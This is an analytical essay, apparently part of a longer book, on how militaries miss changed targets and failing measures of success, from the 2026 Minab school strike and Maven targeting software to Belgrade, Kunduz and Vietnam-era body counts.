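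## Investigations of strikes on targets that had changed

A strike on a building usually leaves more records than a drone that transmits nothing, because staffs plan it well in advance and several offices handle the file. If the strike goes wrong, investigators can often work out who knew what about the target, and when. The most informative recent case is the US missile attack of 28 February 2026 on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack came on a school day, in the first hours of a US and Israeli air campaign.

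The weapon was a Tomahawk, a pre-programmed cruise missile. Before the launch, AI software helped the staff build the target list. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The objective was already out of date at launch, so the case mainly concerns how people and software handle old records.

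The Pentagon has apparently not released its own review. Most of the inside information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. A UN inquiry and several independent groups worked from satellite images, videos and interviews.

### The attack and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The school's staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and went on to a supermarket, where he heard the explosions ten minutes later.

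Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not establish the number, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes three strikes. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that two munitions hit the building a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

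Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and takes many minutes to arrive from a ship, so the second missile was probably in the air when the first struck. To save the children upstairs, someone would have had to see the first impact, recognise the building as a school and redirect the second missile when it had almost arrived.

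The death tolls differ as well. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. It identified 123 children and 34 adults by name and puts the upper limit at 168 deaths, the Associated Press reports. The UN mission gives at least 156 deaths. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iranian officials have used that figure since. However, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to state media. Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 deaths, according to The New York Times (2026). The Airwars figure is the safest minimum because it is based on victims identified by name.

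### From naval base to school

The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times established from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

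According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

The school was not completely separate from the base. The Associated Press places it inside the same walled compound, and some of its pupils were the children of Guard officers. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) defends the military's need for time to investigate. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that Iran had put the school on an active cruise missile base, and adds that there is no evidence the Guard ever gave up its authority over the site. Those facts could help explain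 why an analyst misread the building, but they do not make a school full of children a military objective.

The captain's decoys had been under the trees for sixteen hours, while the record on the Minab school had been wrong for about nine years, though nobody had tried to hide the change. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets and paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea. Then the war made the navy one of the main targets. A sudden change in priorities like this can send a force to the sites whose records it has checked least.

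### The analyst's note

In June, Bloomberg reported that an American analyst had spotted changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. Torpey explains that the analyst entered the remarks in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database for targeting, and that they never reached the people who prepared the strike.

A US official gave the Associated Press a stronger version, in which the analyst identified the building as a school. That should have been enough to take the building off the list, whereas a remark about new walls might have led a busy reader to ask for another picture or do nothing. Without the text of the note, it is hard to know how much difference the missing connection made.

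Either way, the analyst did not end the detection delay, and neither did the scout without a radio. But the scout was far away from the people who needed the information, while the analyst worked for the same government as they did.

An unfinished software transition may be part of the explanation. The DIA oversees both an older database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS, and the transition has run late. When Bloomberg asked about this, a spokesperson did not address the delay and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to The Decoder. An analyst had found the problem seven years before the strike.

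### Warnings that the data was old

The DIA sent Central Command data on the building with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there used the data to produce coordinates for the missile. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, people who knew the preliminary findings told The New York Times that investigators did not yet understand why nobody had double-checked the data.

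CNN's sources said in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen). The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets and included repeated calls to verify the old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

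If this is right, the system worked as far as the fourth step of the chain, and commanders went ahead despite a sign that something might be wrong. But a warning that a record is old is weaker than a warning that the target has changed, because it would also have appeared on old records that correctly identified missile bunkers. None of the published accounts describes a warning that mentioned a school.

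Warnings that a target's record is old are easy to override one at a time. If one old record in fifty describes a site that has since changed, a commander who ignores the warning will be right 98 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 such targets, however, the commander will approve about 20 that are wrong, without knowing which.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Torpey reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, this pace left less time for additional confirmation.

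The pace of the strikes explains less than it seems to, because a school that has stood in the same place for about ten years can be checked long before the shooting starts. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the compound probably came from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. If comparing old and new pictures takes an hour per target, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Real checks may take longer, and the full list was probably much longer than the one for the first day, but the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military commands. The haste removed the last chance to find an error that had already gone unnoticed for years.

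The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm reduction staff. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and studying the risks to them before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Both Allam and Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, report that the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Such teams across the department lost about 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched (Torpey).

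Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year, but they were judging many strikes together, so it is unclear whether the old team would have caught this error. The wrong record survived from 2022 to 2025, while the programme existed. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The cuts stopped the office from updating it. They did not create the bad data, but they removed people who were trying to correct it and who might have asked, before a major attack, what else stood near the base.

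### What users expected of Maven

Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and cuts hours of work on target lists to minutes. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September, some people at Central Command relied too heavily on it. They expected it to flag outdated records and contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why they thought it would (Torpey).

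This goes beyond ordinary automation bias, because people were also reassured by the lack of a warning. That lack is reassuring only if the system can detect the problem, and no one has shown that Maven could warn users about an out-of-date building record. A user who knew this would have had a reason to check the record by hand.

The hours that the software saved may also have mattered. Someone who assembles a target folder by hand has to open the pictures, read the dates and copy the details, and may notice something odd while doing so. Nobody designed that tedious work as a safety check, so nobody would have thought to replace it when the software made it unnecessary. There is no published evidence that this happened at Minab, but automation could plausibly lengthen the detection delay in this way even as it makes every step faster.

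CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the target-development platform displayed warnings about old data, some users may have correctly expected the warnings but misjudged what their superiors would do. The warnings could also have appeared in a different program, or only to people at a different stage of the work. A record of what each person's screen showed would settle this.

In any case, people approved the strike. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval helps when a target has changed only if the person approving the strike has newer information than the software, or time to look for it.

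### The dispute over blame

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and two people who knew its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. The company has since added checks for such problems to Maven. Palantir has a commercial interest in this answer, but it is probably right about where the error began, because someone failed to update the record years before the software recommended the target.

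Albergotti's sources directly blamed human analysts, who they said overlooked changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology, including Claude, was an unlikely cause. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

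The way planned targets are normally reviewed is a good argument for more automation. Former officials told Albergotti that people look over a target again in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for software that compares images pixel by pixel if they notice something odd. The software therefore runs only after a person has noticed something, which is the wrong order because it is best at finding changes that people overlook.

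Even if an AI system could have found the school, the systems in use may not make strikes safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the military's early experiments with AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI reduced harm to civilians. Albergotti's article also appeared less than three weeks after the strike, before the reports on the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and users' reliance on Maven.

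CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. They allege that commanders knew the data was old and had the authority to wait, which is the most serious charge. It is also the one that most needs supporting documents, since anonymous officials from one part of the military or intelligence services may want to shift the blame to another.

These explanations are compatible. Analysts let a record go out of date, a software user assumed the program would catch the error, and a commander in a hurry overrode a general warning. Any one of them could have prevented the strike by acting differently. On present evidence, AI did not create the mistake, but relying on it probably weakened one of the last checks. Treating the strike as simply a human error or an AI error would leave two of the three problems unfixed.

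### The UN's finding of recklessness

The UN mission published its report (A/HRC/63/61) on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. This supports the outdated-target explanation, because a stray missile would be a problem of accuracy. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that credible civil society organisations thought verification failures, including reliance on old intelligence, were the most likely cause.

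The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It argued that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had struck the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. In the mission's view, this "went beyond mere negligence" (Torpey).

Just Security had been more cautious in March. It agreed that using years-old data on a fixed site that satellites could photograph freely is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. But it interpreted the statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring intent and knowledge for a war crime, and thought a mistake caused by an outdated database would fall well short. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit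 a school.

The disagreement is partly about law, because the mission accepted recklessness as sufficient, and partly about what commanders knew. If CNN's report is accurate, they knew that many of their records were old, which makes recklessness easier to argue than it was in March. It is still debatable whether a general warning about a whole set of targets amounts to awareness of a substantial risk at this target. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned to the legal question in November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

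The mission's evidence consisted of interviews, images, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements, according to YAC News. This is strong evidence of where the missiles landed and what stood there, but much weaker on what an officer at Central Command saw on screen. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes replies that attack the UN Human Rights Council and the Iranian government but do not address the building's history.

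### Learning from the strike while the war continued

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, Bloomberg's sources said. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment. The third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, Cohen reports. Interviews with people involved in the strike could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran, but Central Command had restricted access to the interviews.

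A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more study. Both claims may be true, but if one record was nine years out of date, others on the same list probably were too. The people best able to find them needed to know how this one had been missed. Similar errors can remain in the database while an inquiry carefully works out who was to blame.

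### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States made a similar mistake during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, before software like Maven existed. On 7 May an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had proposed the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

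George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An officer had the arms agency's street address and estimated its position on a map from the numbering of buildings in nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The real headquarters was a few hundred metres from that position. The military then checked the location against its databases of places it must not hit. These still listed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved in 1996.

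So a bad map technique, not the embassy's move, put the building on the target list, and the error went unnoticed because the databases were outdated. At Minab, the record of the target itself was out of date. A staff with perfectly current target records can still repeat the Belgrade error if it neglects its list of protected sites, and Bryant's account suggests that the Pentagon was neglecting that list before Minab.

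One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues about it in the days before the attack. The officer did not suspect that it was an embassy, and the mission went ahead. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff was "spread thin".

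China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If the American account is correct, the case suggests that a mistake like Minab can happen without AI, and that a slower process run by people would not reliably prevent one.

### The train at Grdelica

In the same campaign, a passenger train reached a target after the bomb had left the aircraft. On 12 April 1999 an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia, which NATO regarded as part of a supply route for Serbian forces. An officer on the aircraft steered the bomb using a television picture from the bomb's nose. According to General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, the train appeared on the screen less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb away.

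At least ten people died in the strike. NATO showed the press the cockpit video, which later turned out to run several times faster than real time. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that even on a critic's slower timing, the officer probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

In those seconds, the operator had to notice the change, understand it, decide what to do and move a control. In the refugee example, these steps were spread over twelve minutes. A better display might have helped a little, but checking the railway timetable before the attack, or watching the line for an approaching train before releasing the bomb, would have helped more.

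The officer then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the first explosion had pushed the train forward, and the second bomb hit it as well. Clark said smoke and cloud had obscured the view. The committee found no basis for investigating the first bomb and was divided over whether the crew had been reckless with the second.

By then the crew had seen the train and could have reconsidered. Their objective was still to cut the bridge, which was still standing. A crew that judges its progress by the state of the bridge has a reason to continue, even though the train meant that continuing could do far more harm.

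### The hospital at Kunduz

The crew that attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 had far more time. They were flying an American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target while it fires. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the centre, counted 42 dead.

The hospital had not changed. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the US military, most recently a few days earlier, and they were on the list of places that forces must not attack. The intended target was a different building, an Afghan intelligence compound that Taliban fighters had reportedly taken. The crew had moved away from the area after what seemed to be a missile attack, and its equipment then pointed the sensors at an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that fitted the description and picked the hospital.

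General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence in November 2015:

1. About a minute before firing, the crew reports the coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters has the list of protected sites but does not realise that the coordinates match the hospital's.
2. 2:08. The gunship opens fire.
3. 2:20. An officer at Bagram takes a call from MSF, which reports that its hospital is under attack.
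4. 2:37. The headquarters and the special operations commander realise the mistake. The gunship has already stopped firing.

MSF disputed the American timing and said the attack lasted about an hour. Even on Campbell's account, 17 minutes passed after a clear warning from the victims before someone able to stop the attack recognized the mistake. The gunship had cameras, a radio and a crew who controlled every shot, so neither a lack of supervision nor a weapon acting alone can explain the delay. People had to connect a telephone call about a hospital with an attack they believed was on another building. A computer could have compared the reported coordinates with the list before the first shell was fired.

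### Where each warning stopped

At Belgrade and Minab, the military had years to discover its mistake, and extra seconds over the target would have made little difference. At Grdelica, the officer did need more seconds. Kunduz falls between these cases, because relaying phone calls to the gunship faster could have saved people during the attack. An abort command would have been most useful at Kunduz. At Minab, it would have depended on someone noticing the mistake within minutes, after staff had missed it for years.

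Like the inquiries into the Patriot accidents, these four cases can show where warnings get lost but not how often.

| Strike | When the change happened | When it could be seen | Who saw it | Why that did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Between 2013 and about 2017, as the building became a school | For about nine years, in satellite images and later online | Local people, and a US analyst in 2019 | The analyst's note did not reach the targeting staff, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data |
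| Belgrade, 1999 | 1996, when the embassy moved | For about three years, at a publicly known address | Visitors and diplomats; one intelligence officer doubted the target but did not suspect an embassy | The databases still had the old address, and the officer's doubt did not halt the mission |
| Grdelica, 1999 | After release of the first bomb, when the train reached the bridge | In the last seconds before impact | The officer steering the bomb | There was too little time to steer away; the crew then released a second bomb at the other end of the bridge |
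| Kunduz, 2015 | The hospital did not change; the crew chose the wrong building before firing | Before the attack, by comparing coordinates with the protected list | MSF staff, who phoned a US officer during the attack | Headquarters missed the match, then took 17 minutes after the call to recognise the mistake |

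## How commanders learn that a measure of success has failed

Nobody at a headquarters that directs thousands of strikes can examine each one, so commanders follow a few numbers that summarise them. Those numbers can keep improving after they have stopped measuring progress toward the aim of the war. This can cause a larger mistake than a wrong record about one building, which can mislead a staff about one strike.

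In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the American political scientist Scott Gartner proposed a theory of when commanders stop trusting a strategy. He argued that military organisations choose quantitative measures in peacetime and judge their wartime strategy by one or two of them, which he called dominant indicators. They respond less to an indicator's level than to how fast it changes. An admiral will tend to keep the same strategy while the enemy sinks merchant ships at a very high but steady rate, but will look for another if the losses suddenly start to grow much faster.

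One of his cases is the British decision in the First World War to sail merchant ships in convoys, with warships as escorts. In February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its submarines sank merchant ships without warning. Monthly losses to submarines were roughly as follows:

| Month in 1917 | Tons sunk | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 330,000 | – |
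| February | 520,000 | +190,000 |
| March | 565,000 | +45,000 |
| April | 860,000 | +295,000 |

In April the Allies lost 167 ships for every submarine they sank, their worst ratio of the war, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2022). On 26 April Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, recommended convoys, and the next day his superiors agreed to work out a scheme. The change came 12 weeks after the German campaign began, in the month when losses accelerated most, as Gartner's theory would predict. But the Admiralty was also under political pressure. On 25 April the prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced that he would visit the Admiralty to investigate its methods, according to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare. The loss figures can't show whether the accelerating losses or the political pressure mattered more.

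The Admiralty had also misled itself with the weekly count it published of ships entering and leaving British ports. The count, about 2,500 each way, included small coastal vessels and every call at every port, which made losses look slight and convoys impossible to organise. Commander Reginald Henderson found from Ministry of Shipping records that only some 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week. If submarines sank 40 of those in a week, the loss would be under 2 per cent by the published count and about 30 per cent by Henderson's.

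Gartner contrasts the convoy decision with the Second World War, when the British navy did not change its policy after German submarines began attacking in groups called wolf packs. He says organisations seldom replace a dominant indicator. A headquarters can therefore miss a failure because the indicator no longer tracks the aim, or because things get worse too steadily to cause alarm. He also argues that people in the same government often disagree about a war because they watch different indicators.

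Gartner reports that his model predicted decisions better than both a standard model of how organisations behave and a model in which they react directly to the enemy's moves. But he tested it on only four cases, and a researcher who identifies the indicator after the event can more easily find one that fits what happened.

### Why the US Army counted bodies in Vietnam

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. Daddis notes in *No Sure Victory* (2009) that they counted troops ashore, ground taken and Germans killed or captured, and that gains in ground and enemy dead led to victory. In South Vietnam, communist guerrillas lived among the villagers and there was no front line, so taking ground meant little.

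Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, had made his name at Ford by managing with statistics, and he wanted numbers for the war too. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, he and the secretary of state gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, several goals for the year, including some for the security of the population and one to wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought wearing down the enemy had to come first. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) explains that the body count was meant to reveal a "crossover point", after which the enemy would lose people faster than it could replace them.

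Daddis argues that the army measured more than the body count, contrary to common belief. For example, staffs scored the security of 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets every month and combined the scores into one national figure. But Mushen and Schroden describe the body count as the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968, so it fits Gartner's idea of a dominant indicator.

Units often could not confirm how many people they had killed. Some inflated their figures to please headquarters, and some included civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61 per cent of those who replied said that units often inflated the count. The overall total may still have been about right, because the enemy also lost people whose bodies nobody could count. A more serious fault was that even an exact count would not have measured progress towards the aim.

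For example, on 6 November 1966, during Operation Attleboro north-west of Saigon, one American soldier was killed and 23 were wounded, and the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties. Major General William DePuy, who had taken control of the fighting, was extremely satisfied. But Daddis points out that the guerrillas drew much of their power from a political organisation in the villages, which the Americans overlooked while they searched for enemy battalions.

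The enemy could also influence the count by choosing when to fight. Army historian William Hammond later concluded that under President Lyndon Johnson's limits on the war "the practical initiative rested with the enemy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Absolves Media in Vietnam*. Alain Enthoven, head of the Pentagon's systems analysis office, had told McNamara much the same in May 1967, estimating that the communists could hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the United States sent. If he was right, sending more troops could not produce the crossover, and a rising count mainly meant that the enemy had decided to fight more.

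### An order that enemy strength must fall

To find the crossover point, analysts had to know the enemy's strength as well as its losses. In *Failures to Communicate*, the historian Edwin Moise (2018) used archives to trace how the strength figures changed. On 15 August 1967 Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, Westmoreland's chief of intelligence, told the people who compiled them that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he believed that enemy strength really was falling. In October the command stopped counting political cadres and part-time village militia, which lowered the total. President Johnson received the new figures in memos that left out the reason for the drop.

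Davidson may well have been right in August. But the communists then built up their forces for the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnamese cities at the end of January 1968. Between October and January the official estimate fell by about 10,000. Officers at the same headquarters looked at the evidence again years later and concluded that the real figure had risen by more than 20,000.

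Several people had noticed at the time that the estimates of enemy strength were too low. Norman House, whose team evaluated enemy strength in the northern provinces, regularly received reports of unusually large forces coming down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the enemy's supply route from the north, but he could "seldom if ever" get permission to add a newly arrived unit to the official list. Lieutenant General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the region around Saigon, also knew this and moved troops towards the city in January. Yet nobody at his headquarters seems to have clearly warned the general commanding American units inside Saigon, about 30 miles away.

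Joe Hovey, a CIA officer, had found signs of a large offensive in captured documents and helped write a report in December warning of it. The warning was correct but convinced few people, because Hovey was relying on official strength figures that wrongly showed an enemy too weak to carry out such a plan. The captain could likewise doubt an accurate report of enemy troops in pickup trucks if every other report that day still placed the company in its carriers.

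Johnson was also getting wrong figures for American deaths. An office in Westmoreland's headquarters reported each day how many Americans had died the day before, but never added deaths it learned of late. In the week ending 17 February 1968, the daily figures that reached the president came to 42 per cent of the real total. He also had access to accurate weekly totals, but apparently never compared the two. The press received only the weekly totals, and Moise thinks some reporter would have spotted the problem if the daily figures had been public.

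Tet also shows how a country can divide over a war when people judge it by different indicators. On 5 February Johnson said that Westmoreland had killed 20,000 communists and lost 400 Americans, and called this "a major, dramatic victory". It was a victory by the body count, but American deaths were also rising, and Hammond found that public support for the war fell by 15 percentage points whenever total US casualties grew tenfold.

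McNamara had agreed in December 1965, two months before the Honolulu summit, that no military action would guarantee victory. "We have been too optimistic," he told Johnson. The body count still became the main measure of success and remained so until 1968. Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and offered talks on 31 March 1968. Reinstein (2018), in a dissertation on intelligence in the war, argues that Johnson and most of his advisers used intelligence to confirm what they already believed. That would help explain why the many doubts had so little effect.

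### When it is reasonable to carry on

Friedman (2013) argues in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment* that even a perfectly rational commander would find it hard to tell when to abandon a failing strategy, so persistence is not always a sign of stubbornness or dishonesty. A gambler who keeps losing at a slot machine has reason to think it pays out badly, because every pull is the same gamble. War, however, is often cumulative. Each month of fighting may wear the enemy down with little visible result until the enemy gives in, so a commander can reasonably become more hopeful as the months pass without success.

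Suppose a general thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that bombing will ever make the enemy negotiate, and that if it does, this is equally likely to happen in any of the first ten months. At the start, the chance of success in the next month is 5 per cent. After nine months of failure it has risen to 9 per cent, but the chance that bombing will ever work has dropped from 50 per cent to the same 9 per cent. A general who considers only the chance of success in the next month therefore has reason to be more hopeful than at the start, even though the general should have nearly given up on the strategy.

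Friedman also warns against judging decisions by their outcomes. In May 1953 the US National Security Council described the search for an acceptable settlement in Korea under existing conditions as "hopeless", and two months later the two sides signed an armistice. The warning is a fair defence of some optimists in Vietnam, but not of Davidson's directive, because commanders can't revise their beliefs rationally if they have told their own analysts what to conclude from the evidence.

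### Favourable reports from Iraq and Afghanistan

After Vietnam the Pentagon largely abandoned this kind of measurement. The practice returned with better computers, and in Iraq and Afghanistan staffs tracked measures of performance and measures of effectiveness separately. Mushen and Schroden, analysts at the research organisation CNA, found that the old problems had returned too. Demand for assessments grows when progress is hard to see, so commanders face the most pressure to show progress when they have made the least. Some senior commanders chose measures that matched the message they wanted politicians and the public to hear. Several headquarters later had to overhaul their assessments to make them useful for planning too.

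*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a RAND study, criticises over-reliance on aggregated numbers, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. Suppose attacks fall in one district because the government has won people over, and in another because the insurgents have taken control and have nobody left to attack. A headquarters that adds up the attacks will count both as improvements, even if nobody is trying to make the figures look good. *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan* (White, 2017) traces part of the problem to assessment practices designed for conventional wars, in which defeating the enemy's army largely decides the outcome.

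More data did not solve this problem. In War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, a writer recalls meeting a conference organiser who could have had a drive with 47 terabytes of "metrics" on the Afghan war in 2009, and complains that the military still did not understand what was going on.

A measure can also become too favourable by accident. NATO's command in Kabul reported that enemy attacks had fallen by 7 per cent in 2012. In February 2013 it admitted that attacks had not fallen. Its staff had left some of the Afghan forces' reports out of the count. Those forces were taking over more of the fighting, so the missing reports mattered more each month. The command soon stopped publishing the figures.

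### Carriers destroyed and convoys lost

The captain's brigade could repeat these mistakes on a smaller scale. Suppose it now holds the bridge and has to get 20 supply convoys across it each week. Its loitering munitions hunt armoured carriers to protect the convoys. After the first week the enemy abandons its carriers and attacks the convoys with mines and from pickup trucks. The abandoned carriers are then easy targets for the munitions.

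| Week | Carriers destroyed | Running total | Convoys across, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 15 |
| 6 | 9 | 39 | 14 |
| 7 | 9 | 48 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The number of carriers destroyed is a measure of performance, and the number of convoys that get across is a measure of effectiveness. If the staff has decided to review the mission whenever fewer than 16 convoys get across in a week, the review comes at the end of week 5, four weeks after the change. Bad luck alone would rarely trigger a review, because if each convoy still had a 95 per cent chance of crossing, five or more would fail in only about one week in 400.

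A staff that behaves as Gartner describes would wait until week 7, because convoy losses that rise by one each week look like a steady trend. A staff that watches the weekly number of carriers destroyed has no reason for a review until week 8, when there are no carriers left to hit. By then the enemy has stopped 44 convoys. The running total of carriers destroyed never prompts a review, because it can't fall.

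The convoy figures are the better guide, but they are harder to collect. They come from another unit, perhaps days late, whereas the munition's video can show a burning carrier within seconds. A busy staff may come to rely on the carrier count only because it is easier to get.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which hit the school in Minab on its first day, quickly produced numbers like these. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in *Newsweek*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven software, and 13,000 within a month. The total kept climbing, but after the first day they averaged a little over 400 targets a day, less than half the opening pace. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told the White House and the Pentagon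 that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios.

The results looked much worse when measured against the war's aims. On 11 June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of the stated goals. Four days later, in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse described the war as ending with no nuclear deal and the Strait of Hormuz open, as it had been before the war. Turse is a harsh critic of the war, but even this modest result did not last. O'Connor reports that by late November Iran was striking US forces in the region and few oil tankers would risk the strait.

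Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said militaries use these targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not assess whether hitting more targets wins a war. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that the mistake is older than AI, because strategic air power had failed before and failed again with AI support.

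The campaign's defenders also have a case. In March Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", a claim about judgement rather than the number of strikes. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. The software was never meant to decide whether a war makes sense. Destroying missile launchers and ships can also be a military aim in itself, in which case the number destroyed is a crude but relevant measure. Friedman's argument applies to bombing as well, since a month without a settlement doesn't prove that the strikes had no effect.

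Cooper's warning about the target list shows that the command reported a problem to its superiors. But the warning came more than four months into the war, and it resembles week 8 in the example, when the staff asks questions because it has run out of things to hit. A shortage of targets can occur whether a campaign is succeeding or failing. AI may have helped by accident, since a slower campaign would have taken longer to use up the same list. In another war, AI could have the opposite effect if software keeps finding new targets of little value and the list never runs out.

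Feldstein infers from how leaders talked, and from their apparent surprise at the outcome, that they took strike counts for progress, but this remains unproven. Nobody has published the assessments that the president and the commanders saw, and officials may boast about one number in public while following another in private. The published record does show that strike totals were easy to find and that official measures of effectiveness were not.

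A strike count also leaves out the political cost of a strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can anger a third country whose support a settlement depends on, but it still adds one to the count. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without that check, a force can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

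### From years at headquarters to 40 minutes over a road

Archives are good evidence of who knew what, and when. Historians can find the day Davidson signed his directive, compare the official estimate with a later one, and trace a warning to the point where people stopped passing it on. Laboratory experiments can't measure the time between the first written doubt and a change of policy, because it can last for years.

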